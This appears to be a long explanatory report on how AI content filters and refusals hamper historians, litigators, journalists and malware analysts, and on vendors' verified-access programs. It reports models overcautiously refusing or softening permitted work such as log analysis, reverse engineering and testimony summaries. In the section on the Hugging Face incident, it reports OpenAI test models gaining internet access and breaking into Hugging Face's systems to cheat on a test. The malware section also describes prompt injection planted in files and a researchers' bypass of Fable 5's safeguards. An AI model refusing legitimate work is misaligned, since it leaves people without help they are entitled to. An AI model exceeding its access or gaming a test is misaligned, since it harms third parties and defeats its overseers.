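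In *AI assistants in the archive and the lure of 'instant history'*, Finn and Khosrowi discuss chatbots that answer questions from digitized collections, such as one at the European Parliament's archives that runs on Claude. They point out that institutions choose what to keep and digitize, often leaving out marginalized groups, and that a chatbot adds another layer of interpretation between the reader and the documents. They worry that users will mistake its answers for a comprehensive view of the past. If the model also blocked or softened violent passages, its answers could leave out the same groups that are already underrepresented in the archive.

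### A detail missing from a Holocaust testimony

Jan Burzlaff, a historian at Cornell University, asked ChatGPT to summarize the testimony of Luisa D., who fled into the Polish forests with her mother in 1942, when she was seven. The summary omitted that when Luisa was dying of thirst, her mother cut her own finger with a stone and moistened her daughter's lips with the blood.

Burzlaff described the case in a September 2025 article in the journal *Rethinking History*. The article is mainly about how historians should write now that machines can produce fluent summaries, and it proposes five principles, such as putting interpretation ahead of description. It draws on ChatGPT's summaries of five testimonies recorded in 1995 in La Paz, Kraków and Connecticut. According to ScienceBlog's *Why ChatGPT Can't Handle Holocaust Stories*, Burzlaff's students liked how quickly ChatGPT sorted testimonies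 into themes such as "childhood in hiding." Burzlaff objects that survivors' memories don't fit such themes. The publisher's press release, Scimex's *Chat GPT overlooks heartbreaking details of the Holocaust*, quotes Burzlaff saying that AI systems "excel at coherence but falter at contradiction."

The omission has at least three possible explanations, and neither account attributes it to safety training. The first is length. A 300-word summary is 1.5% as long as a 20,000-word testimony, so most details have to go. The second, which is close to Burzlaff's own view, is that models favor what is typical, and few testimonies contain anything like this. The third is that safety training has taught the model to avoid graphic material.

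Some evidence makes the third explanation plausible. In the paraphrasing test by Ferrara and colleagues, only 15.6% of the taboo sentences were still taboo afterward, although the model didn't have to shorten anything. But those sentences contained slurs and obscenities, which are a different kind of disturbing content from a mother's sacrifice. In *Safety Pretraining* (2025), researchers tried to rewrite sensitive texts as safer training material. When they asked for summaries that avoided explicit details, the summaries often skipped critical parts of the original. Burzlaff presumably didn't ask the model to avoid such details, though it could have learned a similar habit in training. Dai and colleagues didn't measure this, but they warn that it may become more common as OpenAI replaces refusals with partial answers, which they say often obscure violence and historical atrocities.

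ScienceBlog's description of another testimony, however, suggests that ChatGPT could handle brutal facts. Samuel W. recalled receiving 25 lashes in a concentration camp without groaning, after which a German officer praised him. ChatGPT could process these facts but missed how strange it was for a man to be beaten and then praised for bearing it. A model that was simply avoiding violence would have been more likely to leave out the lashes. Length and a tendency to favor typical material therefore seem the more likely causes in Burzlaff's case, but a handful of summaries isn't enough evidence to be sure.

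### A test that could separate the causes

The quickest check is to ask the model to translate the whole passage about Luisa D., since a full translation doesn't need to be shortened. If the translation omits the blood, length can't be the reason. If it includes the blood, the model will at least mention it when translating, though it might still leave it out of a summary.

A fuller test would use three versions of the testimony that differ in one detail. In the first, the mother gives her daughter water from a flask. In the second, the daughter sucks on a button her mother gives her to keep her mouth moist, which is unusual but not graphic. The third is the original. The model would summarize each version many times, at several lengths, and a researcher would count how often the summaries include the detail.

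| Cause of the omission | Expected result |
|---|---|
| Length alone | All three details survive about equally often, and more often in longer summaries |
| Preference for the typical | The flask survives more often than the button or the blood |
| Avoidance of graphic material | The blood survives less often than the button |

The blood is the most memorable of the three details, so a good human summarizer would probably keep it most often. A model that kept the blood and the button equally often might therefore still be avoiding the blood somewhat. As a baseline, the researcher would need summaries of the same lengths written by historians. Even then, the test would show only that the model avoids graphic details. To find out whether safety training is the reason, the researcher could compare versions of an open-weight model from before and after that training.

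Karkehabadi, Hassanpour and Banchs (2026), in *COVERAGE-TRACE*, use a related idea to detect omissions. They leave the summary as it is, change one fact in the source, and measure how much less likely the summary becomes in the eyes of a language model:

$$\Delta = \ell(S \mid X) - \ell(S \mid X')$$

Here *S* is the summary, *X* is the original source, *X′* is the source with the fact changed, and *ℓ* is the average log-probability the model assigns to each token of the summary. Δ should be large if the summary includes the fact, because changing the source should then make the summary a noticeably worse fit, and close to zero if the summary omits it.

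This method scored between 0.76 and 0.83 (0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect) on 80 pairs of summaries, each with one summary that included a given fact and one that didn't. The best of the other methods tested, which compare the texts directly, scored 0.64. But this method also responds to changes in wording that don't affect the meaning, and correcting for this lowered its score to about 0.6. Someone must also name the fact in advance, and the method can show that a fact is missing but not why.

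### Safeguards for historians

A historian can find blocked passages by numbering every sentence or paragraph, asking the model to put the same number on each translation, and using a simple program to list the missing numbers. Counting error messages can miss gaps, because one German sentence in Tekgürler's test returned neither a translation nor a flag. Tekgürler also warns that software often skips to the next sentence after an error, which hides the gap. A numbered placeholder at each gap keeps it visible to later readers and to any model that summarizes the translation.

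Retrying recovered only 16% of the failed Ottoman sentences and 10% of the German ones. Loosening the filter worked much better in the course paper, and a second model or a human translator can translate the rest. If gaps remain, a table of how many passages are missing from each chapter, and what they are about, lets readers judge how far to trust a claim such as "violence is a minor theme."

Softened passages are harder to find than missing ones because the translation still has as many passages as the source. *When the Gold Standard isn't Necessarily Standard* (2025), a study of how to evaluate translations of informal writing, distinguishes omitting an offensive expression from censoring it, which means replacing it with something milder. A historian who reviews a sample can usefully record the two separately, since counting passages will reveal only those omitted entirely.

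Some automatic checks can help to choose that sample. Source Library, which tests models on scanned historical pages, runs the same page several times and compares the results. It also compares the lengths of different models' outputs. These checks are meant to catch invented text, but an unusually short translation could also mean that something was left out. A third check converts the original and the translation into lists of numbers that represent their meaning, and flags pairs that are far apart. Nobody seems to have tested these checks on softened text, and a translation that turns "slaughtered" into "killed" might pass all of them. Classifiers that rate how offensive a text is can't safely replace a reader either, since the best one that Ferrara and colleagues tried agreed with their language experts only 55% of the time.

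To check a model's summary, a historian first has to decide what it should have included. *OmitEHR* (2026), a system for checking summaries of hospital records, judges separately whether a sentence in the source belongs in the summary and whether the summary covers it. It learns to make the first judgment from summaries that clinicians wrote. Historians rarely have a comparable collection, so they have to choose the essential passages themselves. They should do so before they look at the model's summaries, because a fluent summary can make whatever it left out seem unimportant.

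Working in smaller units, as Trainin and colleagues did, also reduces how much a summary has to leave out. Instead of one page on the whole interview, a historian could ask for two sentences on each exchange, including a quotation from the survivor. The model would then be summarizing only one answer when it decided whether to include the mother's cut finger, and if it still omitted that detail, the historian would know which few hundred words to reread.

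## Reviewing evidence in litigation and investigations

Before a civil trial in the United States, each side can require the other to hand over relevant documents, including damaging ones, in a process called discovery. In a harassment suit, the employer may have to produce the emails that prove the harassment. The party that holds the documents searches them itself, and under Rule 26(g) of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure its lawyer signs for the result after a reasonable inquiry. The search doesn't have to be perfect, but if a content filter kept a model from reading the worst emails and nobody noticed, the lawyer has signed for a search that missed the most important evidence.

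Lawyers use models for this work because there is so much to read. *Court Evaluates Generative AI Review Under Established Discovery Principles* (Toal, Chepiga and Gotler, 2026) describes the review in *Schulte v. LinkedIn*, an antitrust case. The relevant files belonged to 19 people, two of whom alone had about 800 gigabytes. LinkedIn planned to narrow the files with 25 search strings, then use an AI tool to identify which results the plaintiffs were entitled to. The plaintiffs put the number of documents at 204,444. An attorney can review 30 to 50 documents an hour, according to Microsoft's *How Relativity built AI for legal data intelligence* (2026). At that rate, one person would need roughly two to three and a half years of full-time work to review them all.

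### How models sort the documents

LinkedIn's tool came from Relativity, a legal software company. Lawyers write instructions that explain the case and what counts as relevant. Relativity's user guide, *aiR for Review*, recommends that they test the instructions on documents people have already labeled and revise them where the model's results differ from the labels. Before running the full set, they should also compare the model's results on a larger sample with senior reviewers' decisions. The software sends each document separately to an OpenAI model on Azure, and the model carries nothing over from one document to the next. This loses the connections between emails, as splitting a file does.

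For each document, the model returns a score from 0 to 4, reasons for the score, a counterargument and supporting quotations. The lawyers can then produce the high-scoring documents or have people check them first.

Courts have accepted an older method, technology-assisted review, since 2012. It uses a classifier that learns from documents lawyers have labeled. The law firm Quinn Emanuel points out that such a classifier may perform poorly on unusual documents, because it needs examples for comparison. Language models used in discovery may refuse to judge a document because its contents are disturbing, a risk the classifier doesn't pose because it has no safety training.

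### What happens to a document the tool cannot analyze

Relativity's *Analyzing aiR Review results* explains that a document the tool fails to analyze gets a score of −1 and an error message. The tool can fail because a document has too little text or too much, because of a communication problem, or because it can't find the model's quotation in the document. Some failed documents are worth retrying, but one that is too long will fail every time.

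None of the listed messages mentions a content filter. Relativity may have an arrangement with Microsoft that prevents most blocks, or a block may appear as an "uncategorized error." A lawyer who sees that error on a folder of threatening emails can't tell whether a filter caused it.

Failed documents get a score of −1 and irrelevant ones get a 0 or a 1, so a team that sets aside everything below 2 would set aside the failed documents too. The team should separate the −1 scores first, retry those documents where that might help, and have a person read any that remain unscored. It should also check that the scored and failed documents add up to the number it submitted.

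### Court orders on unprocessed documents

No ruling from 2025 or 2026 seems to address a document that a content filter blocked. The closest guidance comes from *James v. Cerebras*, a case in the federal court for the Northern District of California in which authors accuse a chip company of training language models on pirated books. The two sides agreed on detailed rules for AI review, and a magistrate judge approved them in July 2026.

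Under these rules, each side must identify the types of documents it excluded from AI analysis and explain how it reviewed them instead. eDiscovery Today's *Comprehensive ESI Protocol Includes Hyperlinked Files, Generative AI and More* (2026) lists the order's examples, including images, poor scans and documents "deemed incompatible with LLM processing." Emails that a filter always blocks would arguably belong in that last group. The rule less clearly covers a few emails that fail unexpectedly partway through a review, since it concerns types of documents.

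The rules also set a target for accuracy. Lawyers review a random sample of the documents that the AI discarded, and the share that turns out to be relevant is the elusion rate. If this exceeds 3%, the parties must discuss how to correct it. The sample has to give a margin of error of 2 percentage points with 95% confidence, which requires about 2,400 documents:

$$n = \frac{1.96^2 \times 0.5 \times 0.5}{0.02^2} \approx 2{,}401$$

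A review can pass this test and still lose the most important evidence. Suppose the employer in a harassment suit produces 5,000 relevant emails and discards 100,000 documents, including 400 threats that a filter blocked. If the review made no other mistakes, the elusion rate is 0.4%, and the employer has found 5,000 of the 5,400 relevant documents, or 93%. The discovery lawyer Twigger writes in *The First Stipulated ESI Protocol For Generative AI Review* that lawyers can generally defend a figure of 70–80%.

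The sample should include about ten of the threats. The elusion rate would still look excellent, so someone would have to read those ten documents and notice what they had in common. If the employer kept the failed documents in a separate folder and sampled only the others, the measured rate would be zero.

Twigger also warns that combining methods compounds their losses. If search terms find 80% of the relevant documents and the model recognizes 90% of those, the party finds 72% overall. A filter that blocks 5% of the relevant documents before the model sees them would reduce this to about 68%. The *Cerebras* rules require a party to disclose any plan to combine methods and let the other side sample the excluded documents.

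These rules bind only the parties that agreed to them, and Twigger stresses that the federal rules don't require such disclosures. In *Schulte*, where there was no such agreement, the plaintiffs asked for LinkedIn's elusion estimates and error rates, but the court refused because they had not identified a specific deficiency. The size of the document set was not enough to justify the request. A plaintiff who suspected that a filter had removed threats would therefore need evidence, such as a reply that quotes a missing email.

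The *2nd Stipulated Order re Discovery of ESI* (2025), an earlier agreement filed as a proposed order in the same court, the Northern District of California, addresses part of the problem. Under it, a party can't withhold a responsive document merely because the party's electronic search missed it. That helps once somebody has read the email, but not if everyone assumes the model read it. An employer with a list of 500 documents the model failed to read would probably struggle to call its search reasonable if nobody had opened them.

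### Court records that Gemini blocked

AI is also used on criminal evidence. *United Kingdom*, a country profile from Oxford's Blavatnik School of Government, lists evidence review among the justice system's uses of AI and names police, prosecutors, courts and defense lawyers as users. Developers of legal tools have reported that requests were blocked even when the documents were official records.

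*PROHIBITED_CONTENT on legal report*, a post by AD1 on Google's developer forum, describes using Gemini 2.5 Flash to summarize and index public decisions of EU courts. For some decisions, Gemini returned the code PROHIBITED_CONTENT instead of a summary. The collection included cases about violence, sexual offenses and minors. AD1 asked whether Google had a formal review that could permit this work, and the only reply suggested adjusting the safety settings.

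A company that runs a research service for Turkish lawyers had a similar problem. In *False-positive PROHIBITED_CONTENT block on legitimate legal-professional content*, iber_technology said that Gemini had blocked a question about a client's personal relationship, which was relevant to the client's defense against a fraud charge. According to the company, the question involved no minors, and the answer would have contained no sexual content. The company had already noted that the settings don't affect this type of block, but the reply still recommended changing them and declined to give guidance on the company's situation.

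That advice probably wouldn't have helped either developer. Google's *Safety and content filters* lists PROHIBITED_CONTENT as a filter that customers can't configure, and says it usually indicates child sexual abuse material. The adjustable filters are a separate system and are off by default on the model AD1 was using.

These are the developers' own accounts, and neither gives a failure rate. AD1's case is plausibly explained by the subject matter, since a filter built to detect child abuse might react to a judgment that describes it. The fraud case looks more like a plain mistake, but nobody else can check without the blocked text. Gemini also failed on Tekgürler's one-sentence test statement about an assault, so the problem doesn't seem limited to legal documents.

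If a legal database left out every decision that Gemini couldn't summarize, searches might return most property disputes but miss many of the cases with child victims. Indexing the original text of every decision and marking which ones lack summaries would be safer.

A separate Google filter can block answers that a lawyer may need to trace payments in a fraud case. It stops answers that might expose sensitive personal data, such as bank account or national identity numbers, and customers can't turn it off.

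### Adjusting the filters

Azure customers can set a separate severity threshold for each category of harm. Microsoft's *How to configure content filters with Azure OpenAI Service* sets out the choices:

| Setting | Low severity | Medium severity | High severity | Who can use it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strictest | Blocked | Blocked | Blocked | Any customer |
| Default | Allowed | Blocked | Blocked | Any customer |
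| Loosest without approval | Allowed | Allowed | Blocked | Any customer |
| No filter | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed | Approved customers |

A lawyer who runs into a block would first find out which category caused it, then raise the threshold for that category on the input, the output or both. This could be enough for emails full of insults, but not for a detailed account of a murder that the filter rates as high severity, because every setting available without approval blocks such text. The lawyer would then have to apply to turn the filter partly or fully off.

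Many lawyers can't apply to change Microsoft's content filters, because Microsoft accepts requests only from customers and partners that one of its account teams manages or that belong to an eligible program, and they must meet further requirements. The forms now call the filters "guardrails." Changes to abuse monitoring need a separate request. An older version of Microsoft's *How to configure content filters with Azure AI Foundry* was even stricter. It limited applications to managed customers and said that it was not possible to become one at that time. A small law firm without an account team may still have to buy a product from a company that has approval.

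Google's *Safety settings* states that the adjustable filters for harassment, hate speech, sexual content and dangerous content are off by default for Gemini 2.5 and later models. Customers can turn them on and choose how readily they block. In the Gemini API, the filters block text based on the probability that it is harmful, regardless of severity. For example, Google says "The robot punched me" might score higher than the more violent "The robot slashed me up." On Google Cloud, the default method considers both probability and severity.

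Google Cloud restricts access to one filter option, which removes automatic blocking but still returns harm ratings. A law firm could use these ratings to decide which documents to send to an experienced reviewer. Turning the filter off gives no ratings. Google doesn't change the adjustable filter for a model version after releasing it, so those settings should behave consistently during a review that lasts several months.

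Google's fixed protections are broader than the code PROHIBITED_CONTENT suggests. Google's *Understand and configure safety settings* lists child exploitation, cyberattacks and dangerous weapons among the severe harms these protections cover. An investigator reviewing a seized weapons manual could therefore have trouble even with all the adjustable filters off.

Amazon requires approval to loosen content moderation on its Nova models. AWS's *Amazon Nova now supports the customization of content moderation settings* (2025) announced that approved businesses could adjust the settings for safety, sensitive content, fairness and security. At launch, this applied to two models in one US region, and customers had to ask their account manager whether they qualified. An Amazon post, republished by HKU SPACE AI Hub as *Teaching models to forget*, says the default controls may obstruct the work of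 some customers, such as a legal team with sensitive evidence.

| | Azure | Google | Amazon Nova |
|---|---|---|---|
| Default | Blocks medium and high severity | Adjustable filters off | Standard moderation on |
| Without approval | Change the thresholds | Turn adjustable filters on or off | Standard moderation applies |
| With approval | Turn filters partly or fully off | Receive ratings without blocking, on Google Cloud | Adjust moderation in four areas |
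| Fixed limits | Sexual content involving minors, according to a forum moderator | Child safety and other severe harms | Protection of children and privacy |

For other developers' models, AWS advises customers to check the developer's policy before spending any engineering time. Customers can add their own filters through a service called Guardrails.

The model itself may still refuse whatever the filter settings, as in Mujtaba's forum post. One reply there suggested GPT-5.1 or GPT-5.2 because GPT-5.4 seemed more restrictive. That is only one person's impression, but a lawyer who has approval to turn off a filter might still have to change models and test the new one on the same documents.

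### A vendor with unfiltered access

Some lawyers get around these limits by buying a product from a company that has negotiated access. The legal software company CaseMark found that it couldn't effectively summarize material about sexual assault or hate crimes with filters on, so it went directly to model providers to have them removed, according to *Streamlining sensitive content review*, a post on its website (Meritt, 2024).

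The post's main example is a race discrimination case against Stanford Health Care, in which a law firm that used CaseMark won a $20 million verdict. Meritt writes that models would normally block the hate speech in that case. The verdict doesn't show how well CaseMark worked, because the post doesn't compare the software's summaries with the evidence or explain what they contributed to the trial.

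CaseMark also advertises summaries "without omissions or alterations." Removing a filter can't guarantee that, because the model can still soften a slur, as happened in the paraphrasing test by Ferrara and colleagues. A law firm considering such a product should ask which filters the vendor has removed, for which models, and what happens when the model itself refuses.

The post is best read as a vendor's account of what was possible in 2024. It shows that at least one company says it obtained such access for legal work, and it gives a good reason for wanting it. A prosecutor relying on a filtered summary could miss evidence of guilt or innocence. Meritt adds that lawyers should still review the case material themselves.

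### The Epstein files

Journalists and researchers face similar problems with public records. In *Modified Content Filters / Managed Customer access*, a November post on Microsoft's support forum, van Halen (2025) asked how to get permission to remove Azure's filters for CrimeOwl, a service for investigating crimes and cold cases. CrimeOwl had already chosen the loosest settings but kept having problems. It wanted to make public files about the convicted child sex offender Jeffrey Epstein available to journalists and researchers.

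A moderator working for Microsoft replied that filters on sexual content involving minors, explicit acts of violence and real-world exploitation apply to every customer, and that no approval could fully remove them, even for journalism or forensic work. CrimeOwl could still apply for modified filters, which would reduce unnecessary blocks.

This answer conflicts with Microsoft's instructions, under which approved customers can turn the filters off completely, so that no severity level is blocked. The instructions are probably the better guide on violence, since a forum reply isn't a statement of policy. On minors, the moderator's answer matches Google's and Amazon's limits. An applicant would benefit from asking Microsoft for a written list of what remains blocked.

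The moderator also suggested masking explicit details before sending a document to the model. That may be acceptable for sorting files by date or finding names, but it works poorly for summarizing evidence of abuse, because the masked details may distinguish a serious allegation from a vague one. Unless another program does the masking, someone also has to read the document.

By February 2026, the US Department of Justice had released a collection of more than 3.5 million documents, 180,000 images and 2,000 videos. The Reuters Institute, a journalism research center at Oxford, interviewed people at five news organizations about how they searched it. The department's search page was hard to use, so several of the organizations built or borrowed better search tools.

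The BBC copied the files into its own database and built a search system. Its reporters searched for unusual words because common ones such as "investment" returned too many results. The *Guardian* used an internal system called Giant. The *Miami Herald* used a legal discovery platform called Everlaw and Google's Pinpoint, which can read scanned pages and transcribe recordings. The *New York Times* used AI to label documents, extract text from images and recordings, and find passages by meaning as well as by exact words. It treated the results as tips that reporters had to verify.

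None of the editors mentioned blocks or refusals in these interviews, perhaps partly because of how they used AI. An ordinary keyword search doesn't require a model to write anything, so safety training can't interfere with it. A model that labels documents could still skip some, and a reporter who searched only by label would never find those.

Keeping a plain text search alongside the AI tools protects against this and lets people find things that nobody thought to label. One of the BBC's most important stories, about the former Prince Andrew apparently sharing confidential documents with Epstein, began when a listener searched the files for initials, shortened names and places.

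### Sexual material involving minors

The Epstein release also contained child sexual abuse material, according to Charley Maher of the investigative outlet Bellingcat. Some members of Bellingcat's online community of about 40,000 people were studying the files, and Maher told the Reuters Institute that it was important to avoid sharing that material in the community. The same caution applies to uploading it to a model.

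None of the approvals that Microsoft, Google and Amazon describe publicly cover child sexual abuse material. According to AWS's *Amazon Bedrock abuse detection*, if an image appears to show child sexual abuse, Amazon may block the request, store and review the image, and report it to the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children, the US organization that receives such reports. The customer may also have legal duties. AWS's *Deployment of Amazon Nova Forge Models in Amazon SageMaker Inference abuse detection* requires customers who build their own versions of Nova to keep illegal images out of what they upload.

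Even people with a legitimate purpose can't lawfully copy images of child sexual abuse freely. In US federal criminal cases, the Adam Walsh Act of 2006 requires these images to stay in the custody of the government or the court. Defense lawyers and their experts normally examine them at a government facility. Investigators therefore work with the images on controlled systems, and a lawyer can't send them to a commercial AI service as they might other evidence.

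A newsroom or law firm with a large mixed collection should separate images and videos from text before uploading anything. Using a cloud model to find illegal images would mean uploading those images too. If the organization finds material that appears to show child abuse, it should stop copying the files and get legal advice on reporting them.

A judgment or a survivor's statement can describe abuse without containing an illegal image, and lawyers have to read it. A model that follows OpenAI's rules might summarize the charge, the dates and the people involved, but the full statement may still trigger a filter that customers can't turn off. If it does, a person has to read the statement, and the case file should record that the model did not review it.

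## Analyzing malware and threat reports under verified access

Threat-intelligence analysts study attackers to help others keep them out. They collect malware, reports of past break-ins and posts from criminal forums, and try to determine who is behind an attack, how it works and which computers it has reached. A model can explain what a piece of code does, extract the attackers' web addresses from forty reports, or translate a forum thread in which someone offers stolen passwords. During 2026, safeguards blocked enough of this work that Anthropic and OpenAI now verify some users' identities and loosen the safeguards for those who pass.

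### Why the material looks like an attack

Malware is working code, so quoting it doesn't make it less dangerous. An analyst's questions can also match an attacker's. An analyst asks how a program hides from antivirus software in order to detect it, but a criminal who has bought the program might ask the same question in order to hide it better. OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026) gives the example of "find vulnerabilities in my code," which could come from someone who plans to fix the flaws or to exploit them.

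After criticism of Fable 5's filters, Anthropic published the four categories into which its classifiers are supposed to sort security requests.

| Category | Examples | Intended treatment by Fable 5's classifiers |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited use | Writing, improving or debugging malware | Block |
| High-risk dual use | Break-in tests, developing exploits | Block |
| Low-risk dual use | Dark web research, finding flaws that other models can already find | Allow many requests, but block a large share as a safety margin |
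| Benign use | Reverse engineering malware, analyzing logs, responding to an intrusion | Allow |

Reverse engineering means taking a program apart to work out what it does. Anthropic treats it as benign, so blocking it is a mistake by the company's own standard. Reading criminal forums probably counts as dark web research, where Anthropic knowingly blocks many harmless requests. An analyst could therefore have more trouble using a model to read a forum thread than to reverse engineer the malware advertised in it.

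Taking malware apart can also be hard to distinguish from debugging it. An analyst who receives a damaged sample has to repair it before watching it run in a sealed test environment. This is a normal part of the job, but a classifier could easily place it in the prohibited category. An October version of Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* (2026) warned that the safety classifiers on the company's general models might interrupt malware analysis, and told professionals whose work was blocked to apply for looser safeguards.

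### Files that address the model

A hostile file can contain text written for the model that reads it, which is called prompt injection. For example, an attacker might add a comment to a program saying that the file is a routine update and that AI tools should report it as safe. This takes almost no effort.

The harm depends on what the model can do. A model that only writes summaries can produce a wrong summary, which is already serious if it leads the analyst to discard the file. An AI agent that can run commands or send messages might act on the instruction.

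Defenders usually tell the model to report any instructions in the file without following them, in line with OpenAI's rule for quoted text and attachments. This helps, but a model can still be fooled, so defenders also limit what it could do if that happens. OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) recommends running security work in isolated environments with no access to sensitive systems or the open internet, and reviewing an agent's riskier actions before it takes them. Alex Goller of the security company Illumio likewise says controls on agents belong "in your infrastructure, not in the model," as quoted in Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI Launches Two-Tier Security Access Program Alongside GPT 5.6 Cyber*.

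A conventional malware scanner makes a good second check because text written to persuade an AI model has no effect on it. If the scanner flags a file that the model classified as safe, a person should look at it. Text addressed to an AI reader is also a useful clue that a file may be malicious, since legitimate software has little reason to include any.

### The complaints of 2026

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on June 9. Mythos 5 used the same underlying model with fewer safeguards and went only to selected partners. Three days later, the US government imposed export controls on both models after learning that Amazon researchers had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards. The order barred foreign nationals from using either model. Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone, and most customers could not use Fable 5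 again until July 1.

Security researchers criticized both the order and the safeguards. Willison (2026) quotes security researcher Kate Moussouris's account of the test that led to the order. In that test, researchers asked Fable 5 for a security review of open-source code with known flaws and new code in which they had planted flaws, and it refused. Moussouris argues that the restrictions harm American cyber defense, and Willison adds that security flaws are the most important bugs for a coding model to fix.

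Anthropic's own tests support part of this criticism. Several less capable models, including Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, could find the same flaws that the Amazon researchers found with Fable 5, so blocking Fable 5 from finding them offered little protection. Anthropic nevertheless trained a stricter classifier, which stops the reported technique more than 99% of the time. The company acknowledged that the classifier would also flag more harmless requests during ordinary coding and debugging.

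Scientific American's *The U.S. restricted Anthropic's powerful Fable model* reports that dozens of security experts and executives urged the government in an open letter to lift the restrictions. They argued that cutting off access could slow the people who find and fix flaws before criminals use them. Alan Woodward, a professor of cybersecurity at the University of Surrey, feared that foreign customers would switch from American companies to Chinese ones.

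In July, the American company Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets, turned to a Chinese model to investigate how an AI agent had broken into some of its systems, because commercial models had blocked its requests. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) describes how its security team tried to reconstruct the attack from a log of more than 17,000 events. The team needed to submit large volumes of real attack commands and hostile code, which triggered the safeguards on the commercial models it tried first.

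The team then ran GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, on its own computers. The model helped them build a timeline, identify the stolen credentials and separate real damage from decoys. Hugging Face says this took hours instead of the usual days. According to *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face*, Claude Opus and Fable were the models that had blocked the work. Log analysis and incident response are on Anthropic's list of benign uses, so any blocks by Fable were errors. Refusing the code review was closer to what Anthropic intended, since its safety margin covers many such requests.

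Hugging Face doesn't say how many requests failed or how it worded them. It also has a commercial interest in open models, and its chief executive, Clem Delangue, has opposed restrictions on them. Delangue told Forlini (2026), in *Hugging Face says it resorted to a Chinese AI model*, that a team in the middle of an incident needs tools that will examine hostile code and won't get its account flagged. David Sacks, the Trump administration's former AI and crypto czar, cited the case as a reason not to limit American models on tasks that Chinese ones perform without trouble. But Hugging Face itself wrote that the episode was not an argument against safety measures on commercial models.

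The attacker turned out to be OpenAI's own models. OpenAI said that models it was testing had gained internet access and broken into Hugging Face to find information that would help them cheat on the test. According to SANS, a security training organization, the models had been running with reduced refusals for security tasks. This matters for verified access because models with loosened safeguards did the damage without any malicious user.

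In August, Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) reported that many defenders were getting high refusal rates from leading models in general, not just one company's.

### Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program

Anthropic's program had one level of access until October 2026, when the company split it into three. The table is based on the current version of Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* (2026).

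| | Defense Access | Red Team Access | Specialized Access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Work covered | Malware analysis, incident response, detecting attacks, checking vulnerabilities | Authorized break-in tests, developing exploits and offensive tools | Authorized tests of critical infrastructure, research into the most severe techniques |
| Who may apply | Organizations and individuals | Organizations only | Organizations only |
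| Plans | Any paid plan | Enterprise and API | Enterprise and API |
| Approved users | No default limit for organizations | Up to 75 | Up to 25 |
| Target for a decision | Two days | Two weeks, currently longer | None |

A threat-intelligence analyst would normally need only Defense Access. Independent researchers, bug bounty hunters and volunteer open-source maintainers can also apply for it. Anthropic's target is now two days, down from seven business days in October.

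An individual applying for verified access needs a government photo ID and may have to take a live selfie. An organization also supplies its legal name, address and registration number. All applicants describe their security work and how Claude will help with it. Organizations must confirm that they use multi-factor authentication and replace their API keys, the passwords that software uses to reach the model, at least once every seven days.

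Starting December 15, 2026, Defense Access users will need a login method that resists phishing, such as a hardware key. Anthropic will also stop accepting static or long-lived API keys, and recommends a system in which software proves its identity and receives short-lived credentials instead. An analyst's script that sends malware reports to Claude every night could stop working on that date.

Red Team Access requires much more evidence. A testing firm can qualify with a recognized accreditation or recent public credit for finding a vulnerability. A smaller firm without either must have been registered for at least a year, employ two testers with offensive security certifications, publish information about its testing services, and supply a recent client reference or a redacted report. All firms also need background checks, company-controlled devices, and limits on outgoing network traffic.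 Anthropic and the US government jointly review each application for Specialized Access.

Approval covers work on the organization's own systems, so an analyst who examines malware for clients needs a separate approval for that service, with a target turnaround of about one week. This is usually a managed service, in which the firm's staff operate Claude, check the work, and give the client only the finished result. Firms with Defense Access can also apply to build Claude into a defensive product if customers can't direct the model or see its raw output. Anthropic doesn't yet accept applications for products in which customers write their own prompts. Serving clients without approval is grounds for removal.

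Some activities remain forbidden at every level, including extortion, election interference, denial-of-service attacks, physical damage, the mass destruction of data and any request with a stated malicious intent. Malware analysts handle evidence of all of these. The rule on intent applies to the request, so an analyst who asks for a translation of a ransom note doesn't break it. However, a classifier might not always distinguish the analyst's request from the note itself.

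Anthropic says that approved users may still run into blocks and refusals. Sometimes this happens because an administrator hasn't yet assigned the access, a step most products require after approval. The choice of model can also be the cause. The program covers recent versions of Mythos, Opus and Sonnet, but its list doesn't include Fable, so an analyst who keeps using Fable after approval may see no change.

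The program also adjusts only the cybersecurity safeguards. If a criminal forum contains posts about both malware and poisons, Anthropic's other filters still apply to the posts about poisons. The program also doesn't help historians, lawyers or moderators whose difficult material is unrelated to computer security.

In October, Anthropic said it was more cautious with organizations that mainly serve military, intelligence or law enforcement customers, because those customers were more likely to repurpose what they received. It also considered whether a government could compel an organization to share its access. The current page no longer includes this explanation, but the policy may not have changed. A company that analyzes malware mostly for the police should be ready to explain who receives its work.

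### OpenAI's Trusted Access for Cyber

OpenAI started Trusted Access for Cyber in February 2026 as a pilot alongside GPT-5.3-Codex, a model for programming. Individuals could verify their identity online to get fewer interruptions, while teams that needed more permissive models had to apply to an invitation-only program.

In April, OpenAI set out to expand its cyber defense program to thousands of individuals and hundreds of teams, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI expands its cyber defense program with GPT-5.4-Cyber for vetted researchers*. Users in the highest tiers received GPT-5.4-Cyber, a model trained to refuse less security work. It could also reverse engineer compiled programs, which matters to malware analysts because they rarely have the source code. At the time, Anthropic was giving its strongest security model, Mythos Preview, to only about 40 organizations, as Axios' *OpenAI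 opens powerful cyber tools to verified users* (2026) reported. By December, individuals with Defense Access could also use a Mythos model.

OpenAI's *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026) compares responses to the same request at three levels of access. When a user with ordinary access asked GPT-5.5 to demonstrate that a published flaw could be exploited, either a filter blocked the request or the model declined and offered a scanner for the flaw instead. With trusted access, the same model wrote the demonstration. It still declined to try the exploit on a live website, which GPT-5.5-Cyber agreed to do. Trusted access to GPT-5.5 also covered malware analysis, so most analysts didn't need GPT-5.5-Cyber.

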